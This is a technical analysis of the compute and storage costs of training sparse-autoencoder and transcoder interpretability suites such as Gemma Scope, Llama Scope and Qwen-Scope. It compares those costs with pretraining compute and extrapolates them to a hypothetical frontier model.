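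Five SAEs with different sparsity levels at one site would read five times as much data from disk as one SAE if each loaded the activations separately. Lieberum and colleagues therefore set up servers that read a site's activations once and passed the batches to all the training jobs for that site. If a job fell behind, the servers could read the data again to supply the batches it had missed.

The activations also need shuffling, because those from the same document tend to resemble each other. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) reports that this became a major problem at 100 TB, the size of a dataset of 100 billion 1 KB activations from a one-layer model. Anthropic had split the shuffle into parallel jobs that each read the entire dataset, which took hours at first and later days. It switched to a method in which each job reads only its own share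 and scatters it over many smaller files, and the process repeats until each file fits in memory. In Anthropic's example, three passes are enough to shuffle a petabyte.

Lieberum and colleagues shuffled much less, only within groups of about a million activations. For the 9B model, each group works out to 13 GiB, which fits in one machine's memory. The researchers suspect a perfect shuffle wouldn't improve the results much, but didn't check this systematically.

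The case for saving activations depends on their estimate that storing them for 10 to 100 days costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. If that holds at 100 days, storage would take about 1,000 days to cost as much as one regeneration. They don't give prices, and Google may well pay less for disks than a university would. The estimate also compares storage with generating the activations again, so storage only saves money if the activations are used more than once.

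### Generating them during training

He and colleagues generated activations during training instead of saving them in advance. The language model fills a buffer, and the SAE trains on its contents in random order. When the SAE has used half the buffer, the model refills it and the program reshuffles it. With several GPUs, each one holds a full copy of the language model, while the SAE is split across them. The researchers report that a single Nvidia A100 is enough to train SAEs on a model of this size.

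He et al. estimate that saving the activations instead would take about 2 TB of storage and read speeds of at least 500 MB/s. The 2 TB looks low. At 8 KB per activation, it holds about 240 million activations, while 8 billion would take 66 TB per site. The estimate must be for either a much shorter run or a store that is partly overwritten during training.

In return, the model has to process the same text repeatedly. He et al. estimate that activations are generated redundantly one to two times, but they count only SAEs of different widths at the same site. A team that trained all 256 dictionaries one after another, without sharing passes, would run the model over the text 256 times.

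Generating activations can also be slower than training an SAE on them. Goodfire modified a fast inference server for Kimi K2 Thinking and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines produced the 3 billion activations in about six hours. The SAE in Lieberum and colleagues' timing example trains on about 91,000 tokens per second. At these rates, supplying its activations would take six or seven of Goodfire's machines.

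Saving activations is therefore better when many dictionaries will train on the same ones, especially while the developer is still choosing settings. Generating activations during training makes more sense for one or a few dictionaries, or when disks are too small or too slow.

Generating activations during training also suits a developer who reuses the previous model's settings, though training a full suite of dictionaries on one stream takes many accelerators at once. Whichever method the developer picks, they can reuse the text and disks but have to generate new activations for the new model.

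### The 110 petabytes of Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues at Google report storing "approximately 110 Petabytes of data" for Gemma 3, about five times the 20 PiB (22.5 petabytes) stored for Gemma Scope.

McDougall and colleagues don't say whether all 110 petabytes were activations, how many tokens they covered, at what precision they were stored, or whether they were all on disk at the same time. The formula can show whether activations could account for the total. The five Gemma 3 sizes have 188 layers in total, with vector lengths from 640 to 5,376. Each layer needs roughly four saved vectors per token, because the team trained SAEs at three sites and a transcoder that needs its own input. At 32 bits and 8 billion tokens, as in the first suite, this comes to about 83 petabytes. Longer runs for the widest SAEs and activations from the instruction-tuned models could make up the difference.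 But 16-bit activations for about 21 billion tokens would also take 110 petabytes, so the published total doesn't determine the precision or the token count.

### Training repeatedly on a smaller buffer

All the totals so far assume a fresh activation for every training step. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested whether an SAE can instead train several times on a smaller set. They separate the training budget $N$, the total number of activations the SAE trains on, from $U$, the number of different activations in the buffer. With $N$ fixed, a smaller buffer means more passes over the same data.

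A small buffer may miss rare concepts. If a concept occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens and the samples are independent, a buffer of size $U$ contains no example of it with probability $(1-p)^U$. For a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens, the formula gives about 14% at 20 million activations and practically zero at 160 million. More passes over the same buffer can't help if it contains no examples of the concept. Real activations from one document are correlated, so Koriagin and colleagues use the formula only to motivate the experiment.

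In their main experiment, Koriagin and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream after one middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They used four widths from 16k to 128k latents, three budgets (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations) and eight buffer sizes, from the whole budget down to 1/128 of it. All the SAEs are BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token, here at 32, rather than the number for each token. Koriagin and colleagues measured explained variance on a million held-out tokens, and called a buffer sufficient if its SAE came within 0.005 of the best explained variance for the same width and budget.

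Explained variance rises quickly as a small buffer grows and then levels off. With 16k latents and a budget of 128 million, a buffer of 1 million gives 0.580 and fresh activations throughout give 0.639. These are the results for the largest budget:

| Latents | Best explained variance | Smallest sufficient buffer, and next size tested | Passes over the smaller one | Storage for the smaller one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
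| 16k | 0.653 | 20–40 million | 64 | 153 GiB |
| 32k | 0.681 | 40–80 million | 32 | 305 GiB |
| 64k | 0.703 | 80–160 million | 16 | 610 GiB |
| 128k | 0.720 | 160–320 million | 8 | 1.19 TiB |

Storing all 1.28 billion activations would take 9.54 TiB, so the buffers cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64. The middle two storage values are calculated, and the others are published. The buffer doubles each time the width doubles. When the budget doubled from 640 million to 1.28 billion activations, the buffer stayed the same for the three narrower widths. It doubled for 128k latents, probably because that SAE was still undertrained at the smaller budget.

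Koriagin and colleagues summarise the results by converting repeated activations into an equivalent number of fresh ones:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right], \qquad R = \frac{N}{U} - 1$$

$R$ is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and $R^*$ sets how quickly they lose their value. While $R$ is small compared with $R^*$, a repeated activation is nearly as good as a fresh one. When $R$ is much larger, $N_{\text{eff}}$ levels off at $U(1 + R^*)$ and more passes add almost nothing. They then fitted explained variance (EV) to the effective count and the number of latents $D$:

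$$\text{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\,D^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}, \qquad R^* = 103.3\,D^{-0.526}$$

These constants match the reported results if $D$ is in thousands and $N_{\text{eff}}$ in millions. With those units, $R^*$ works out to about 24 for 16k latents and 8 for 128k, so a buffer can replace one at most 25 times its size for the narrow SAE and nine times its size for the wide one.

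The levelling-off also appeared in SAEs with 32k latents trained on an early and a late layer of Llama and on three Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs of that width needed 40 million activations at the middle budget, the same as BatchTopK. Training on Python code also took 40 million, while training on mathematical text took 80 million.

Explained variance doesn't measure everything people want from a dictionary, so Koriagin and colleagues also ran interpretability tests on 24 of the SAEs. No score dropped sharply at the recommended buffer sizes. But for SAEs with 32k and 64k latents, the automated interpretability score got close to its best only at 160 million activations, two to four times the recommended buffer. Feature absorption, which measures how often a specific latent takes over cases that a more general one should cover, got somewhat worse with larger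 buffers. These are all single runs without error bars, so the smaller differences may be noise.

### What this would mean for Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope's usual budget of 8 billion tokens is more than six times the largest that Koriagin and colleagues tested, so the estimates below are extrapolations. If an SAE with 131,072 latents still needed 160 to 320 million activations, storage would shrink by a factor of 25 to 50. Solving the fitted equations for 8 billion tokens gives a buffer of about 255 million activations, which would reduce storage by a factor of 31. At 32 bits, one site of Gemma 2 9B would then need 3.3 TiB instead of 104 TiB. The same calculation for all 204 sites, with 65,536 latents on the 2B model, gives about 0.5 PiB instead of 17.9 PiB.

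I would not rely on the exact factor. The fit is off by about 0.005 for the widest SAEs at the largest budget, which is as large as the tolerance that defines a sufficient buffer. Halving that tolerance roughly doubles the extrapolated buffer, to about 500 million. The experiment also did not include Gemma models, attention outputs or MLP outputs, and the last two make up two thirds of Gemma Scope's sites. Gemma Scope's widest SAEs have eight times as many latents as any in the experiment. Even so, storage would become a serious obstacle again only if the saving were wrong by a factor of ten.

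A small buffer would also make the choice between the two designs less important. A developer training a single SAE could generate 255 million activations, save them on a few local drives and avoid running the model over all 8 billion tokens. The compute figures for Gemma 2 9B imply that this would cut the total compute for that SAE almost fourfold. A full suite that already shares one pass would save only about 2%. The disks would still have to deliver over 1 GiB/s to each SAE, since the number of training steps stays the same. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running times.

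My main worry is losing rare concepts. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear about 80 times in 8 billion fresh tokens, but only two or three times in a buffer of 255 million. Losing its latent would hardly change explained variance, which is averaged over all tokens, but a safety team may care about that kind of concept. Storing a billion activations per site at 16 bits would be a reasonable compromise. For Gemma 2 9B, that would take 6.5 TiB per site, a sixteenth of what Lieberum and colleagues stored, and the rare concept would appear about ten times.

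## What did the published suites cost compared with pretraining?

Training all of Gemma Scope took about 15% as much compute as pretraining Gemma 2 9B, the larger of the two models it covers at every layer. Training the Qwen-Scope SAEs for Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, took less than 0.01% of the model's pretraining compute. The Qwen Team trained far fewer SAEs on far fewer tokens, and Qwen3-8B had a much longer pretraining run.

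Gemma Scope is the only one of the four large open suites compared here with a published compute total. The totals for the other three are estimates based on the earlier figure of $12nM$ FLOP per token. Pretraining compute is estimated as six times the model's parameter count times its number of training tokens, both as reported by its developer.

### Two percentages for Gemma Scope

In their paper, Lieberum and colleagues put the compute for Gemma Scope at over 20% of GPT-3's. In the announcement on Google DeepMind's website, Lieberum and colleagues put it at about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Gemma 2 9B has about 9.2 billion parameters and trained on 8 trillion tokens. By arithmetic, the two percentages describe nearly the same amount of compute:

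$$0.20 \times 6 \times (175 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

$$0.15 \times 6 \times (9.2 \times 10^{9}) \times (8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.6 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP}$$

Gemma 2 9B took about 40% more compute to pretrain than GPT-3 because it trained on 27 times as much text, even though GPT-3 has 19 times as many parameters.

The 15% is more useful to a developer, but it depends on what counts as training compute. Google trained Gemma 2 9B by distillation, teaching it to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. Lieberum and colleagues exclude the compute for producing those probabilities. If the teacher were as large as Gemma 2 27B, running it over 8 trillion tokens would take another 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP (2 × 27 billion × 8 trillion). Including this would roughly double the compute behind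 Gemma 2 9B and lower the suite's share to about 8%.

The suite also has SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and three layers of Gemma 2 27B, so the 15% figure compares the compute for SAEs on several models with the pretraining compute of one. Pretraining all three sizes took about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, most of it for the 27B model, and training the suite took about 2.5% as much (arithmetic). This lower figure understates the relative compute needed to cover all three models fully, because most layers of the 27B model have no SAEs.

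### Rebuilding the total

Lieberum and colleagues list the width, sites and token count of every group of SAEs in the suite, which is enough to calculate the total training compute. Each run takes $12nMT$ FLOP for $T$ training tokens. The activations have 2,304 numbers in the 2B model, 3,584 in the 9B model and 4,608 in the 27B model. The table counts each dictionary once, regardless of how many sparsity levels it has. The dictionary and token counts follow from the published list, and the FLOP are calculated.

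| Dictionaries | Number | Tokens each | FLOP at one sparsity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 latents, every site of 2B and 9B | 204 | 4 billion | 5.0 × 10²⁰ |
| 65,536 latents, every site of 2B | 78 | 8 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 131,072 latents, every site of 9B | 126 | 8 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ |
| 1,048,576 latents, three layers each of 2B and 9B | 6 | 16 billion | 3.6 × 10²¹ |
| Everything else | 43 | 4 or 8 billion | 8.8 × 10²⁰ |
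| Total | 457 | | 1.17 × 10²² |

"Everything else" includes 26 transcoders for the 2B model, a few extra widths at one layer, and the SAEs for the 27B and instruction-tuned 9B models. The dictionaries in the table have about 34 million latents in total, consistent with the published figure of "more than 30 million".

Training the suite at five sparsity levels takes 5.9 × 10²² FLOP. Running the language models once to produce the activations adds about 10²¹, for a total of 6.0 × 10²². That is 5% to 9% below the two totals calculated from the published percentages, which is close given how coarsely those percentages are rounded.

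The number of sparsity levels is the least certain input. Lieberum and colleagues released "over 2,000" SAEs, an average of at least 4.4 levels for each of the 457 dictionaries. Some widths may have more levels than others, and one extra level for the six widest SAEs alone would add 6% to the total.

The close match also means that the published percentages can include little compute for trial runs. Lieberum and colleagues mention sweeps over several layers and sites to choose one training setting, the bandwidth used to estimate gradients for the JumpReLU thresholds. Either those sweeps were small compared with the final runs or the published percentages exclude them. A team that hasn't yet settled on its training settings will probably use more compute than the published percentages suggest.

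The six widest SAEs account for 30% of the suite's compute, while the 204 narrowest account for 4%. Training one SAE with 16,384 latents at every site of Gemma 2 9B, at a single sparsity level, takes about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.08% of that model's pretraining compute. Lieberum and colleagues argue that a comprehensive suite is essential for ambitious uses such as circuit analysis, which traces a computation through many parts of a model. That is a good reason to cover every site, but a weaker reason to train SAEs with a million latents or at five sparsity levels.

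The share also differs a great deal between the models (all figures calculated, with five sparsity levels):

| Model | Dictionary FLOP | Pretraining FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.5 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²² | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, with its instruction-tuned version | 4.3 × 10²² | 4.4 × 10²³ | 10% |
| Gemma 2 27B, three sites only | 8.7 × 10²⁰ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 0.04% |

The dictionaries for the 2B model took nearly half as much compute as the model's own pretraining. The 9B model has 3.5 times as many parameters and trained on four times as much text, so its pretraining took 14 times as much compute. Its dictionaries took only three times as much, because the model has 1.6 times as many layers and its activations have 1.6 times as many dimensions. Its main SAEs are also twice as wide, but the three widest SAEs, which took nearly half of the dictionary compute on the 2B model, have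 the same number of latents on both models. A suite for a small model can therefore take a lot of compute relative to that model's pretraining.

### Llama Scope

The 256 dictionaries that He and colleagues trained for Llama 3.1 8B cover 32 layers. Each layer has SAEs at three sites and a transcoder, which makes 128 positions in total. Each position has one dictionary with 32,768 latents and another with 131,072. All the dictionaries use the same sparsity level, 50 active latents per token.

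He and colleagues give neither a token total nor GPU-hours in their paper, so the compute can only be expressed as a function of the token count. Activations have 4,096 numbers, which gives:

$$12 \times 4{,}096 \times (32{,}768 + 131{,}072) \times 128 \approx 1.03 \times 10^{12} \text{ FLOP per token}$$

Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The next table shows how much compute it would take to train the dictionaries at several token counts. All the values are calculated, and the H100-hours assume 50% utilisation.

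| Tokens per dictionary | FLOP | H100-hours | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5.2 × 10²⁰ | 290 | 0.07% |
| 1 billion | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 580 | 0.14% |
| 4 billion | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 2,320 | 0.6% |
| 8 billion | 8.2 × 10²¹ | 4,630 | 1.1% |

These values leave out the forward passes through Llama, which could add a lot of compute because He and colleagues generated activations during training. A single pass shared by all 256 dictionaries would add less than 2% to the dictionaries' compute. If each dictionary needed its own full pass, the passes would take 4.1 × 10¹² FLOP per token (256 × 2 × 8 billion), four times as much as the dictionaries. At 8 billion tokens, that would raise the share from 1.1% to 5.7%. The real amount lies in between, depending on how many dictionaries shared each pass.

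If trained on 8 billion tokens, the Llama Scope dictionaries would take about as much compute (8.2 × 10²¹ FLOP) as one sparsity level of the SAEs for the base Gemma 2 9B model (8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP). So for a model with 8 or 9 billion parameters, training a broad set of dictionaries on many tokens at one sparsity level takes about 1% to 2% of pretraining compute, provided that the dictionaries share activations.

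### Gemma Scope 2

Google's second suite is much larger. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of all five Gemma 3 sizes. For each layer, they also trained two transcoders, one with a skip connection and one without. Each SAE and transcoder comes in two widths (16,384 and 262,144 latents) and two sparsity levels, which works out to 20 dictionaries per layer and 3,760 across the 188 layers of the base models. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a matching version for each instruction-tuned model, which doubles the count. Beyond these, the release has multi-layer dictionaries and, at four layers of each model, wider sweeps that include residual-stream SAEs of up to a million latents.

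In December 2025, McDougall and colleagues announced that they had trained "over 1 trillion total parameters" for the suite. Multiplying a trillion parameters by six would give a FLOP-per-token figure several times too low, because the 3,760 dictionaries for the base models already have about 3.6 trillion weights. The SAEs alone have 1.08 trillion weights at one sparsity level, so the published total probably includes each SAE at only one sparsity level. The developers seem to have counted Gemma Scope the same way. They announced "hundreds of billions" of parameters for it, and its dictionaries have about 220 billion weights at one sparsity level but 1.1 trillion at five.

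McDougall and colleagues don't give token counts, so the total compute can't be calculated. The table instead gives the compute per billion tokens for the dictionaries that cover every layer of the base models. Google gives the parameter and training token counts for each Gemma 3 model, and the table's figures follow from these by arithmetic.

| Model | Dictionary weights | FLOP per billion tokens | Pretraining FLOP | Share per billion tokens |
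|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 64 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 9.7 × 10²¹ | 4.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 167 billion | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 1.2 × 10²² | 8.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 485 billion | 2.9 × 10²¹ | 9.6 × 10²² | 3.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 trillion | 6.2 × 10²¹ | 8.6 × 10²³ | 0.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.86 trillion | 1.1 × 10²² | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.5% |
| All five | 3.6 trillion | 2.2 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.7% |

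The dense $12nM$ count is appropriate here because McDougall and colleagues report seeing no benefit in extending sparse kernels to JumpReLU SAEs at the scale they were training.

The dictionaries for the smallest model, with 270M parameters, have 64 billion weights in total, about 240 times as many as the model itself. Dictionary training compute is highest relative to pretraining compute for the 1B model, because Google trained that model on only 2 trillion tokens, compared with 6 trillion for the 270M model. Training each of the 1B model's dictionaries on 12 billion tokens would take as much compute in total as pretraining the model.

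McDougall and colleagues say that they largely kept the method from Gemma Scope and describe only what changed. They don't list token counts among the changes, so the counts may have stayed the same. If every dictionary was trained on 8 billion tokens, the dictionaries in the table would have taken 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 5% of the pretraining compute for all five models. This estimate is only illustrative, because it depends on the token count, and an omission is weak evidence for that number. The table excludes the sweeps at four layers, which add about 0.9 trillion weights for the base models, and the fine-tuning of dictionaries for the instruction-tuned models. That fine-tuning started from the finished base dictionaries, so it may have added much less compute than its share of the weights suggests.

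### Qwen-Scope

*Qwen-Scope* has 14 groups of SAEs covering seven models, with one SAE per layer in each group. That comes to 544 SAEs, all on the residual stream. In its announcement of the suite, Alibaba Cloud gives a token count of 0.5 billion, sampled from the models' pretraining data. The estimates below assume that each SAE was trained once on that many tokens.

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Its SAEs have 65,536 latents and come at two sparsity levels, so there are 72 of them:

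$$12 \times 4{,}096 \times 65{,}536 \times (0.5 \times 10^{9}) \times 72 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

The Qwen3 report gives about 36 trillion pretraining tokens, and the model has 8.2 billion parameters:

$$6 \times (8.2 \times 10^{9}) \times (36 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.8 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The SAEs therefore took about 0.007% of the pretraining compute. One shared pass through Qwen3-8B adds 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which doesn't change the rounded share. At 50% utilisation, training the 72 SAEs would take about 65 hours on one H100.

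The same calculation for all seven models gives 7.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 430 H100-hours. This is slightly more than the 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for training one of Gemma Scope's SAEs with a million latents on Gemma 2 9B. The largest share, about 42%, went to Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers and the longest activation vectors.

The SAEs for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, took 9.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 0.014% of the model's pretraining compute, twice the share for Qwen3-8B. Pretraining took about 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is low for the model's size because only 3.3 billion of its parameters are active on each token. The wider SAEs, with an expansion factor of 64, account for four fifths of the dictionary compute.

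### Why Gemma Scope took so much more

The base Gemma 2 9B model is the fairest comparison for Qwen3-8B. Its SAEs took about 9.6% of its pretraining compute at five sparsity levels (4.25 × 10²² ÷ 4.4 × 10²³), roughly 1,500 times the share for Qwen3-8B. The gap splits into seven factors:

| | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per SAE at the main width | 8 billion | 0.5 billion | 16 |
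| Sites | 126 | 36 | 3.5 |
| Sparsity levels | about 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Main width | 131,072 | 65,536 | 2 |
| Extra compute for other widths | 50% | none | 1.5 |
| Length of activations | 3,584 | 4,096 | 0.875 |
| Pretraining FLOP | 4.4 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 4, in Gemma's disfavour |

The first six ratios multiply to about 370, so the Gemma 2 9B SAEs took about 370 times as much compute as the Qwen3-8B suite. Measured as a share of pretraining compute, the gap is four times as large, because Qwen3-8B was trained on 4.5 times as many tokens as Gemma 2 9B, though it has fewer parameters.

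Token count is the largest factor, and a developer can change it without changing which sites a suite covers. Training the Qwen Team's 72 SAEs on 8 billion tokens each would have taken about 0.1% of Qwen3-8B's pretraining compute. That is still a small share, so the compute needed for this one model probably didn't force the team to stop at 0.5 billion tokens. Whether SAEs trained so briefly are good enough depends on the tests a developer runs on them.

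The choice of sites affects what researchers can do with a suite. The Qwen Team uses its residual-stream SAEs for steering, classifying data and analysing benchmarks. Unlike Gemma Scope's other SAEs, these don't separate the attention sublayer's output from the MLP sublayer's. A developer who wants Qwen-Scope's low compute and Gemma Scope's coverage could train SAEs at all three sites for 0.5 billion tokens, which would take about 0.02% of pretraining compute for Qwen3-8B.

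### Small academic runs

Academic projects often train dictionaries at only a few sites in a model. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models and, for comparison, also trained SAEs on models that generate text from left to right, including Qwen-2.5-7B. These SAEs have about 16,000 latents and cover the residual stream at six layers.

Training the six SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B at one sparsity level takes 4.2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token. The deepest SAE is at layer 27, so producing the activations requires running nearly the whole model, which takes another 1.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. Each billion tokens of SAE training therefore takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 11 H100-hours at 50% utilisation, and almost 80% of that is for running the language model. This is about 0.002% of the model's pretraining compute, based on its 18 trillion pretraining tokens.

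Some of the papers covered earlier report measured GPU-hours. Zeng and colleagues trained a single SAE in 7.91 A800-hours. Under the counting rules, that is about 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0008% of the compute for pretraining Llama-3.2-1B on 9 trillion tokens. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT on that model using about 0.06% of its pretraining compute.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* is the most informative example because it reports the final runs separately from the trials. Training transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took 140 H200-hours, which at 50% utilisation is 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.26% of the model's pretraining compute. Including the 300 hours of single-layer runs and sweeps raises the share to about 0.8%.

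Some published GPU-hour figures measure the compute for using a finished SAE rather than training one. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs from one layer of two small Qwen models to choose and order mathematical problems for training larger models. It reports that processing 103,022 samples with an SAE took about one A800-hour.

### Published figures and estimates

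The second column below gives published figures, and the last two columns give estimates from the arithmetic above. For Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2, the estimates are per billion training tokens because neither suite has a published token count.

| Suite or run | Published | Estimated dictionary FLOP | Estimated share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, whole suite | Over 20% of GPT-3's compute; about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's | 6.0 × 10²², including activations | 14% of Gemma 2 9B's; 2.3% of all three models' |
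| Gemma Scope, base Gemma 2 9B only | 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE | 4.25 × 10²² | 9.6% |
| Llama Scope | 256 dictionaries | 1.0 × 10²¹ per billion tokens | 0.14% per billion tokens |
| Gemma Scope 2, every layer of the base models | Over 1 trillion parameters for the whole suite | 2.2 × 10²² per billion tokens | 0.7% per billion tokens |
| Qwen-Scope, Qwen3-8B only | 0.5 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.007% |
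| Qwen-Scope, whole suite | 14 groups for seven models | 7.6 × 10²⁰ | not estimated |
| Transcoders for Gemma 3 4B | About 140 H200-hours | 2.5 × 10²⁰ at 50% utilisation | 0.26% |
| CLT for Llama-3.2-1B (Draye and colleagues) | 17 hours on eight H100s | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.06% |
| One SAE for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (Zeng and colleagues) | 7.91 A800-hours | 5.4 × 10¹⁷, including activations | 0.0008% |

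## How would the cost grow with a frontier model?

If a developer uses the same recipe on a larger model, training the suite and pretraining both take more compute, and the suite's share of pretraining compute stays about the same. The share falls when the developer pretrains on more text. For a hypothetical frontier model, the Qwen-Scope recipe would take about 0.01% of pretraining compute and the Gemma Scope recipe about 2%. But these recipes might not be good enough for a model that large. Larger models probably need more latents, and covering every concept in such a model could take more compute than pretraining it.

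### The share at a fixed recipe

In a dense transformer, every token passes through all the weights. Each layer of the standard design has four $n \times n$ attention matrices and two $n \times 4n$ MLP matrices, where $n$ is the activation length. That makes $12n^2$ parameters per layer, or $12Ln^2$ for $L$ layers. Pretraining on $T_{\text{pre}}$ tokens therefore takes $6 \times 12Ln^2 \times T_{\text{pre}}$ FLOP.

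An SAE with expansion factor $e$ has $en$ latents, so the $12nM$ rule gives $12en^2$ FLOP per token. Suppose the developer trains $S$ SAEs per layer on $T_{\text{sae}}$ tokens each, counting every site and sparsity level separately. Then:

$$\frac{\text{suite}}{\text{pretraining}} = \frac{12\,e\,n^2 \times S L \times T_{\text{sae}}}{72\,L\,n^2 \times T_{\text{pre}}} = \frac{e\,S\,T_{\text{sae}}}{6\,T_{\text{pre}}}$$

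Both $n$ and $L$ cancel, so the ratio doesn't depend on the model's size. This is because training takes six FLOP per weight per token for both the SAEs and the model, and the SAEs have $eS/6$ times as many weights as the model. The SAEs also train on far fewer tokens. For Qwen3-8B, $eS/6$ is about 5.3 (16 × 2 ÷ 6), but the model trained on 72,000 times as many tokens as each SAE.

The suite's absolute compute does grow with the model. Multiplying the ratio by pretraining compute gives $e\,S\,T_{\text{sae}}$ times the number of parameters, so a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the FLOP to train its suite.

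The formula's estimates are close to the more detailed counts for the two published recipes. The Gemma row covers only the SAEs with 131,072 latents, at five sparsity levels. All the percentages are calculated.

| Model | $e$ | $S$ | $T_{\text{sae}}$ | $T_{\text{pre}}$ | Formula | Detailed count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.6 | 15 | 8 billion | 8 trillion | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | 2 | 0.5 billion | 36 trillion | 0.0074% | 0.0065% |

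The formula is too high in both cases because the real models have more parameters than $12Ln^2$. For Gemma 2 9B, $12Ln^2$ gives 6.5 billion parameters, but the model has about 9.2 billion, mostly because its MLPs are larger than that estimate implies. This error matters little because the two recipes differ by a factor of about a thousand.

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are an exception because their dense compute grows with the square of the model's depth. At 120 layers, a CLT needs about 31 times (123 ÷ 4) as much compute as separate transcoders with the same number of latents and training tokens.

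### A hypothetical frontier model

Developers of closed models rarely publish the numbers used in the formula. Anthropic's paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) omits the size of Claude 3 Sonnet for safety and competitive reasons. There seems to be no reliable public estimate of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026. The example below therefore uses an invented dense model with activations of 16,384 numbers, 120 layers and 30 trillion pretraining tokens. It would have about 387 billion parameters, and pretraining it would take 7.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 39 million H100-hours at 50% utilisation.

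The Qwen-Scope recipe means two SAEs per layer, each with 262,144 latents:

$$\frac{16 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 10^{9}}{6 \times 30 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.009\%$$

That is 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 3,500 H100-hours. The Gemma Scope recipe means 15 SAEs per layer with about 600,000 latents each:

$$\frac{36.6 \times 15 \times 8 \times 10^{9}}{6 \times 30 \times 10^{12}} \approx 2.4\%$$

This takes 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 950,000 H100-hours. It leaves out Gemma Scope's narrower SAEs and its few very wide ones.

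Some individuals use even less compute than the Qwen Team. Two suites on the model-sharing site Hugging Face have one SAE per layer and an expansion factor of 8. *REINS SAE* used 350 million tokens per layer, and *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* used 110 million tokens of code. By the $12nM$ rule, training all 64 SAEs of the second suite takes about 10 H100-hours, and the pass through the 27-billion-parameter model adds about three more. Its developer had a much narrower purpose than a safety audit, which was to select latents for training a small draft model that speeds up text generation.

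The next table applies all four recipes to the hypothetical model. Every result is calculated, and the storage column assumes the developer saves all activations at 16 bits.

| Recipe | Share of pretraining compute | H100-hours | Saved activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* | 0.0005% | 190 | 0.4 PB |
| *REINS SAE* | 0.0016% | 610 | 1.4 PB |
| *Qwen-Scope* | 0.009% | 3,500 | 2.0 PB |
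| Gemma Scope, main width only | 2.4% | 950,000 | 94 PB |

The last figure would be 189 PB at 32 bits, the precision that Lieberum and colleagues used. Training repeatedly on a buffer of 1 billion activations per site would reduce it to about 12 PB at 16 bits.

One shared pass through the language model adds compute equal to a fraction $2/(eS)$ of the SAEs' compute. This fraction is 6% for the Qwen-Scope recipe, less than 0.5% for the Gemma Scope recipe, and 25% for the two small suites because they have few latents to train.

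Assuming an H100 rents for $2 to $4 an hour, training the suite would cost $7,000 to $14,000 with the Qwen-Scope recipe and $1.9 million to $3.8 million with the Gemma Scope recipe, compared with $78 million to $156 million for pretraining. At 20% utilisation instead of 50%, the dictionary costs would be 2.5 times as high. These estimates exclude storage, failed runs and salaries.

Each SAE would also be too big for one GPU. With the Gemma Scope recipe, it would have about 20 billion weights. Storing the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's two running averages at 32 bits takes about 314 GB, which requires at least four 80 GB H100s. This complicates the engineering, but developers who can pretrain a model of this size already split much larger networks across GPUs.

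### Do larger models need more latents?

The cancellation depends on keeping the expansion factor and the token count fixed. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 active latents per token, SAEs for the larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error fell more slowly as latents were added. A larger model has longer activation vectors, so a fixed expansion factor already provides some extra latents, but the experiment doesn't show whether it provides enough.

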